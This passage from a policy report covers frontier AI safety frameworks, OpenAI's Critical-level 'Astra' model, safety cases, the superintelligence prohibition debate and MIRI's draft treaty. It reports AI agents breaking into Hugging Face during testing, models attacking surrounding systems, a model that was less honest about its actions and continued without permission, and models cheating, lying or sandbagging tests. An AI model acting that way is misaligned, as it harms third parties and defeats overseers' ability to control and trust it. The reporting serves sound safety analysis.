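OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's earlier policy ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", and that safety experts were divided over the new version.

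### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It had one at Critical seven months later.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The company further restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the weights and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to some training and acknowledged a need to go beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting that framework.

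On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra also did well on that test, and it discovered and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

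Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule depends on how strictly one reads "halt". It delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under the stricter controls. *Path to Astra* says that safeguards at this level must prevent both attacks by malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It does not refer to a revised framework or to a general Critical standard that an outsider could check Astra against. OpenAI also confirmed that the model needed the safeguards and declared them sufficient in the same post. In OpenAI's defence, its framework told staff to begin work on safeguards as soon as a model looked likely to cross a threshold, and they had been doing so for weeks.

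OpenAI's solution was to release Astra without giving every user all of its abilities. The general version would refuse advanced hacking requests, a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and defenders would get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, OpenAI added separate programs to catch misuse.

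OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack anything on its own initiative by giving it the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI added monitors that automatically stop suspicious activity. It warned users that these might also interrupt legitimate work, which Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted could include work unrelated to cybersecurity.

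Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to continue without permission. In Zvi's view, Anthropic had the stronger model at the time. If so, OpenAI held back while behind a competitor, which is some evidence against Anthropic's claim that a careful company cannot hold back alone. But skipping one release is a much smaller sacrifice than halting training, and OpenAI hoped to build later models from the same base.

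### Safety cases

A capability threshold works best while a model is below it. Once a model can plainly do something dangerous, the developer needs a reason to think it safe anyway. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for years. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that they could help show decision-makers that frontier AI is safe, though questions of method remain open. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, because the developer must show that the danger is under control before carrying on, rather than carrying on unless a test finds a danger.

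*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives an idea of how much a developer would have to show. Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge rewards the more convincing side. The developer must defend four claims:

1. Training has come close to an equilibrium, a point at which neither side could do better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point the system makes mistakes in no more than a small, known fraction of cases.
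3. The error rate will not creep above an agreed limit while people use the system and training continues.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The case fails if any of these is false. A low error rate also isn't enough by itself. A system that made a million decisions a day and got one in 10,000 wrong would make 100 mistakes a day, and the developer would have to show that those mistakes couldn't be disastrous, alone or together.

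On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers work towards safety cases for frontier training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that its guidelines cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They do not cover use of a finished model. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks, and should keep its written reasoning away from the automated graders so that it does not learn to disguise its thoughts. They should also measure how often it recognises that it is being tested, store records that nobody can alter, and have a system that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of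 capability. Zvi was not sure the plan would be enough but thought it would be a huge improvement if fully carried out.

By November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. Because OpenAI cannot yet count on alignment to prevent harm, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, and trains frontier models without live internet access.

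### Companies as their own judges

Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's management may reject its advisory group's recommendations. Both companies make money by releasing models. A commenter under a 2023 post by Leahy and Gabe, two advocates of stopping AGI research, wrote that Anthropic, which Amazon had just promised $4 billion, had a big incentive to decide that its latest model had not reached ASL-3.

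Companies have begun to give outside assessors access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is to spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praised the choice of organisations but pointed out that Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees and that these agreements give them less. Unfavourable findings could embarrass OpenAI, but it still decides whether to train or release a model.

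Neither company argues that self-regulation should be permanent. Anthropic's 2026 policy states that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities.

### Vague and movable thresholds

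Companies can change the rules they set for themselves, as Anthropic has done. In 2024 it downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it would prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. The company no longer thought those safeguards necessary at that level. In May 2025, shortly before applying the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before replacing the whole policy, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

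The replacement was also ambiguous. Doubling the rate of AI progress could have referred to how much researchers get done or how fast AI capabilities improve, and Anthropic had to explain in April that it meant the second. The two can differ greatly, because researchers who work twice as fast may still be limited by the same number of chips. OpenAI's thresholds have drawn similar criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it doesn't specify how much assurance the company needs. OpenAI has since suggested basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

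Some revision is healthy. The Asilomar biologists expected to correct their early guesses, and Anthropic had good reason to think that tests fixed in advance would miss new risks or raise false alarms. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the 2026 revision qualified support, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

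The objection is strong, because version 3.0 removed most of the consequence of failing a test, which is different from improving the test. Also, the agency that relaxed the rules in genetics was paying for the experiments and had no product of its own waiting for approval.

### What the tests miss

Anthropic's review of its policy's first year found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead. It judged the resulting risk minimal, which was probably right for the models of 2024, but the margin was meant to keep a model from crossing a threshold between tests.

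OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. A model might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly in a test. Under its framework, OpenAI responds by finding a test that overcomes this or by assuming the worst plausible result.

Tests can miss more than abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that employees using a model built for long tasks had encountered new kinds of failure that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and improved its monitoring before letting a limited number of people back in. The company saw this as support for introducing models gradually, because nobody would have found the faults without using the model. Gradual introduction is a sensible way to deal with faults that can be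 fixed afterwards, but it offers little protection against irreversible ones. Testing is also risky, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### Do stages make a stop less likely?

Leahy and Gabe objected mainly to the politics of responsible scaling policies. They claimed that many safety researchers privately believed a saner world would halt all progress towards AGI, but publicly endorsed these policies instead. Politicians and investors, they argued, then concluded that there was an acceptable way to continue. They also said Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, which they called lying.

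One commenter replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance. Another doubted that most of the people accused of dishonesty really wanted a halt. Both are good answers to that accusation, but they don't address the practical complaint that a politician who hears only about the $15 may never learn that anyone thinks $20 is necessary.

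The best defence of staged development is that companies have adopted it. No leading laboratory accepted the pause proposed in 2023, but GovAI counts another 11 companies that have followed Anthropic with similar frameworks. GovAI also says these frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its safety practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

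Companies could adopt these policies easily because they wrote the terms themselves and could change them. Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop when it thought it might soon have to stop alone. So the record is better evidence that developers will test their models, build safeguards and publish their reasoning than that they will halt when a rival is close behind. But OpenAI did delay some work on Astra, its most advanced system, because it might qualify as "Critical," a term the company had defined long before it had such a model.

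## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and wanted

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". No developer could lift this prohibition, whereas company rules let each developer decide whether its next model is safe enough.

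The signatories were unusually varied. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton (who shared the Turing Award with him and later won a Nobel Prize), Russell and several Chinese scientists. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry, a papal adviser on AI and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes Bannon's inclusion as part of an attempt to reach Trump's supporters while the White House was trying to loosen limits on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

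The Future of Life Institute had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month. By June 2026 it listed 134,015, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter had.

### A different target and no end date

The 2023 letter named a model that anyone could use and asked developers to train nothing stronger for six months. A laboratory could have complied immediately by cancelling a training run. The Statement concerns a kind of system that nobody had built, so no laboratory had to stop any particular work when it was published. It does not specify when work on a better chatbot becomes development of superintelligence.

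The institute defined superintelligence in two ways. The Statement's preamble describes it as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release requires only that it outperform all humans on most cognitive tasks. A system that beat every human at 60 per cent of these tasks and failed at the rest would meet only the second definition.

The 2025 moratorium has no end date and could last forever, whereas the pause proposed in 2023 would have ended after six months even if nobody had learned anything. The 2025 statement also doesn't specify who should impose the moratorium or how anyone would check compliance. This vagueness probably made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same text, since people who want a world treaty and people who want a national licensing system can both agree with it.

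Campaigners have since added some details to the call. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti describes a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue. His organisation, ControlAI, has shared the draft with congressional offices. Legislators in London and Washington announced separate bills in September 2026. Miotti rejects pacing because he thinks slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, but that is true only if nobody uses the extra time to make AI safer.

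### A risk imposed on everyone

The demand for public buy-in rests on the principle that anyone who exposes other people to serious danger normally needs their consent, or at least permission from a body entitled to decide for them. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and a nuclear power station needs a licence. An uncontrolled superintelligence could kill people in every country, and nobody could opt out. In Hardin's release, Russell points out that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. They may sincerely think the risk is worth taking, but it would also fall on people who have not agreed to it.

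One reply is that societies never get everybody's consent to anything. Motorists, for example, endanger pedestrians who have not agreed to the risk. But elected governments set the rules for motorists, the risk to any one pedestrian is small, and most pedestrians benefit from roads. A few per cent chance of killing everyone is a far greater risk, and no legislature has approved it.

A better reply is that a prohibition also affects people who never agreed to it. A cancer patient whom superintelligence might have cured could reasonably ask who consented on her behalf. Many people think that failing to rescue someone is less bad than endangering them, but a government that forbids a rescue does more than fail to attempt one. So the consent argument is a good reason to take the decision away from the companies, but it doesn't settle what the public should decide.

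### What the polls asked

The institute released a US opinion poll with the Statement. According to Hardin, 64 per cent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo. The institute's summary, quoted in a comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), describes the status quo in unfavourable terms, as "fast, unregulated development".

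Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5 per cent who chose the status quo. A smaller but still large majority, 64 per cent, took roughly the Statement's position.

That result is also partly due to the condition in the question, because hardly anyone favours building a dangerous machine before somebody has shown that it is safe. Pollsters would probably find less support if they asked whether to hold back superintelligence even if this delayed a cure for cancer, or even if China kept developing it.

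In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters, who had to choose one statement from each opposing pair. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. According to The News' *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), respondents preferred human control to speed by eight to one. Because they had to choose between the two, the survey doesn't show how many wanted both.

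Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They also report that about 60 per cent of people supported the six-month pause, which suggests that many supporters had reasons other than extinction. Support for caution seems fairly robust, but none of these questions measured what people would give up for it.

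### Building tools instead

Many signatories want more AI, but of a different kind. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), published seven months before the Statement, sets out a detailed version of this idea. Aguirre traces the worst dangers of AGI to the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In his terms, full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans.

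Aguirre wants developers to leave out at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence, or keep it low enough for people to stay in control. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A personal assistant may be autonomous and general but not especially intelligent. A highly intelligent system that can discuss any subject but only answers questions lacks autonomy. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could transform medicine, science and education without replacing the people who work in them.

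To push companies in this direction, he would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been negligent. In some cases, individuals would face criminal charges. Developers who left out one of the properties, or could guarantee that one of them was manageable, would face only ordinary liability.

To prevent superintelligence, he would also cap the computation used to train and run AI, under an agreement that would have to include at least the United States and China. He admits that better algorithms might soon make such a cap useless.

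The main objection to Tool AI is that tools can easily become agents. A programmer can take a model that only answers questions and write a short program that gives it a goal, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step on a computer, feeds back the result and repeats. This leaves the model unchanged and uses no more training compute, but the whole system now acts on its own. Customers have a good reason to want this, since a tool that waits for approval works no faster than the person approving. Aguirre himself noted that the major companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

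His liability rule partly answers the objection, because a company that sold the finished agent would lose its protection. The rule works less well once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can then write the program, and hardly anyone could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. A limit on running speed would slow the agent down but wouldn't prevent anyone from building it.

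Narrowness looks like a much safer restriction than passivity, since a few hours of programming can't make a model that only predicts protein shapes do a lawyer's work. But narrowness gives up more, because much of what people want from today's AI is its generality.

### Who would lift the prohibition

The Statement doesn't name anyone to decide whether its conditions have been met. Consensus could mean a vote of national academies, a report by an international panel or a lack of serious dissent, and "broad" might mean 60 or 95 per cent of experts. Many of the experts with the best access to frontier models work for the companies that want to build the next ones.

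The wording is also stricter than it first appears, because scientists must agree that development *will* be done safely, which depends on how the developers behave. Even a proven alignment method would not satisfy the condition if a careless company could ignore it.

Safety tests might not produce enough evidence for a consensus. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stayed the same, a system with a 10 per cent risk would pass three tests in a row 73 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk would do so 51 per cent of the time. After three passes, a panel could be fairly confident that a catastrophe was not almost certain, but it would have little idea whether the risk was 10 or 20 per cent.

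Public buy-in is also hard to define. It might require a referendum, legislation or a run of favourable polls, and the institute's polls covered only one country. Meeting the safety condition could help to secure public buy-in, since many people who now oppose superintelligence are waiting for evidence that it is safe.

But some signatories seem to object to superintelligence itself. In Hardin's release, Fry describes it as "by definition" a power that we could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists can never truthfully agree that it is controllable, so the moratorium is really a ban. Bengio signed the same statement, but he discusses there how to "safely advance toward superintelligence" by designing systems that are incapable of harming people. Aguirre's position is between theirs. He calls superhuman general-purpose AI inherently uncontrollable, but allows that humanity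 might choose to build more powerful and independent systems once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

A few writers doubt that alignment would be enough to make superintelligence safe. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence is dangerous in itself, because the only species that has it is also the only one to have created threats to its own existence. One species is weak evidence for a general law, but anyone who accepts the argument will think the call's first condition, that superintelligence be safe, is very hard to meet.

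Bostrom also worries that a moratorium could become permanent by habit, because people may say "not today" each time an agreed end date arrives. The officials in charge will seldom be very old or very ill, so they personally will be able to wait. Competition would normally end this, but a well-enforced worldwide prohibition would remove the competitors. The Statement sets no date for review, whereas the biologists of 1974 proposed a meeting within months to reconsider their moratorium.

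### Doubts about the danger and the date

Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the institute's work "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. Roussel and colleagues quote a similar complaint from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a serious objection to a prohibition in the United States alone. The Statement doesn't specify that kind of prohibition, but it also doesn't explain how to achieve an international one.

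Other sceptics doubt that superintelligence is near, or even possible. Some worry that warnings about it add to the hype around AI by making the companies' products seem more powerful than they are. But if superintelligence is fifty years away, a prohibition on superintelligence alone would stop almost no current work, and a sceptic should find it pointless but mostly harmless. It would do harm if legislators defined superintelligence so broadly that the law also covered useful systems that merely match people at many tasks. Sceptics therefore have more reason to care about how the law defines superintelligence than about whether to prohibit it in principle.

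Some people who build these systems think superintelligence is close. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". He was apparently reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. Nobody had yet verified the proof. Meta could profit from the belief that superintelligence is near, but Wang also urged the industry to stop assuming that it was inevitable, so a sales motive seems less likely.

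### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the subject, argues that waiting is not safe at all, though most of the Statement's supporters treat it as the safe choice. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out consent, because a developer would impose the risk on everyone, while a heart patient accepts it only for himself.

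A simple calculation shows how a delay could save or cost lives. Around 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent. Assume the following:

- If superintelligence succeeds, it immediately ends all those deaths.
- If it fails, it immediately kills everyone.
- Only people alive today count, and each life counts equally, whatever the person's age.
- Waiting brings no other dangers or benefits.

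A year's delay then leads to 60 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented if it had succeeded. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some people who die during the delay would have died in a failed launch anyway. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, a cut of 0.6 points is enough.

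The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay depends on the assumptions. It is about 0.38 points if success would end only half of all deaths, and about 1.5 points if failure would kill only half of humanity. Counting all lives equally also hides a conflict of interest. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying this year and should welcome a delay that makes AI even slightly safer. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of dying this year has little reason to wait. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore allow less delay.

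The same arithmetic limits how long a moratorium can last. According to Common Dreams, Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. If a moratorium removed that entire risk, it could last between about 13 and 27 years before it caused more deaths than it prevented. The real limit would be somewhat lower, because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged. These assumptions could justify a long moratorium but not a permanent ban.

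### Bostrom's models

Bostrom counts years of life rather than deaths. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that success would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, letting them live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching immediately then gives people a longer expected life than never launching, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 per cent. Bostrom does not recommend taking such a risk. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

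Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best wait in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk from launching immediately, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly chance of death is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives the following waits.

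| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and it need not last long if the research is very fast. The longest waits come when the research moves at a moderate speed or when the initial risk is very high.

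The short waits depend heavily on the yearly chance of death, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 per cent to give people an average of 40 more years. In a world of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, about three times as many as his own daily figure implies. His rate is reasonable over a whole lifetime but too high for the next few years, because much of the world's population is young. If we use 0.75 per cent instead, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years. An ageing population would shorten that somewhat, but the best wait would still be years long.

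In Bostrom's models, caring less about the distant future favours a longer wait, as does reluctance to gamble with the life one already has, while the prospect of a much better life after success favours a shorter one. His most important refinement separates the time before AGI is ready from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the real system to study, and to remain quick for about a year. The best course in his models is therefore often to hurry to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

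The Statement would forbid this rush. Which position is right depends largely on whether a developer can keep a finished but undeployed superintelligence under control. Aguirre thinks it is dangerous to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe, because people would face enormous pressure to use it and be tempted to leak or steal it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, which supports his view.

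In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom set out to measure, and he thinks the race towards superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. Another weakness is that Bostrom gives little attention to how likely medicine is to slow ageing without superintelligence, although he accepts that this could justify a much longer wait. Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and according to a note introducing the paper's forum version, it leaves out other important factors.

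### Counting future generations

Bostrom's paper leaves out people who have not been born. Suppose that, if humanity survives, a thousand people will eventually live for each person alive today. Extinction would then mean the loss of about 8 trillion lives. A year's delay, during which 60 million people would die, would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 130,000. Bostrom acknowledges that earlier work, including his own from 2003, found that even very long delays could be best if future people are counted.

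That result assumes that nothing else could wipe out humanity during the delay. If a war or a pandemic had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger, each year's delay would need to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to offset this. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk.

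Counting future generations also makes the potential loss from a permanent ban much larger. If superintelligence would have given them longer and better lives, a moratorium that nobody ever lifted would deny those lives to all of them.

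## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

A month after the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published a draft treaty that sets out who would impose such a prohibition and how they would check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. The halt would end only when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, so it is a moratorium as this report uses the term.

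### Why MIRI expects a catastrophe

The argument starts from how developers make AI models. They use an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights until the model performs well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those weights well enough to say why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Developers therefore can't give a model a goal directly, so they can only reward behaviour that looks right and hope that the goal behind it is right too.

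A wrong goal is a nuisance in a weak model, but a superintelligence with one might kill people, either deliberately, to stop them building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. If it were trying to get as much computing power as possible, for example, it might cover the world's farmland with data centres. Scher's team points out that developers have yet to solve far easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden help, and models still cheat at their tasks and lie about it. The worst faults may appear only in systems too powerful for anyone to correct.

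Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, present this view to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction.

The best reply is that a model's goals need not be alien, even though nobody can read them. Developers train models on vast amounts of human writing and then on human judgements, so the models learn a great deal about what people value. Today's models mostly do what their users ask, which would be surprising if training produced goals roughly at random. Developers can also work towards a superintelligence in steps, correcting faults in each model before building the next, as Belrose argued in 2023, and using each one to help with alignment research.

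MIRI answers that practice on systems people can switch off may not carry over to one they can't, especially if a model behaves well only while it is weak. It also argues that any AI able to solve alignment may be too dangerous to trust with the research. Neither side can settle this with evidence from current models. That makes the book's near-certainty hard to defend, but the case for the treaty needs a much weaker premise. Scher's team cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They note that nuclear regulators act on risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

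However, a 10 per cent risk justifies only a limited halt. On the simple assumptions of the previous section, which count only people alive today, removing such a risk is worth about 13 years' delay. To justify a halt of several decades, supporters would have to estimate the risk as higher, give some weight to future generations or expect superintelligence to cure less.

### Why stop early, and everywhere

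Stopping a dangerous model from being trained is much easier than controlling it afterwards. Peter Barnett, one of Scher's co-authors (not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses), explains in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments therefore have to watch every small cluster that could run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of the weights on different chips and in saved checkpoints, so a developer could not prove to a rival country that it had deleted them all.

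Existing models may no longer be safe enough to leave in use, as Barnett assumed they were in August 2026. A few weeks later, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic had said in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could automate AI research. Barnett counts this ability as catastrophically dangerous because a model that had it could develop a more dangerous successor. If either company's concern is justified, a halt would have to control the use of some existing models as well as the training of new ones.

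Barnett sees no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do, so he recommends acting early. But this argument applies at almost any date. It would have supported stopping at GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI feared a flood of fake news, and we would have given up a lot for nothing.

The case for a worldwide halt is that developers in countries that didn't stop would catch up. Scher's team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

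*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a halt with three alternatives. In the first, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In the second, governments regulate lightly, much as they do now. In the third, countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
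|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by two people who favour a halt. In rating the risk of war as low, they seem to assume that nearly every country has joined willingly.

### The limits on training

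The draft would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't take back published weights, but they could stop people from making large improvements to those models.

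The upper limit is a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the House bill generally treats a system as advanced. It is also below the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so the treaty would forbid developers to repeat work they have already done. The draft sets the limit low to allow for improvements in algorithms.

A developer that wanted permission for a training run would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site, whichever country it was in. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could halt the run if the model began to show worrying abilities, and could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. An Executive Council, initially just the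 United States and China, would sit above the technical body and could act only by consensus. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

### Finding and watching the chips

States can enforce a limit on computation only if they know where the computing happens. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them, remotely if necessary, to run permitted models. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

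The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Running at half their peak speed with low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, whereas 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

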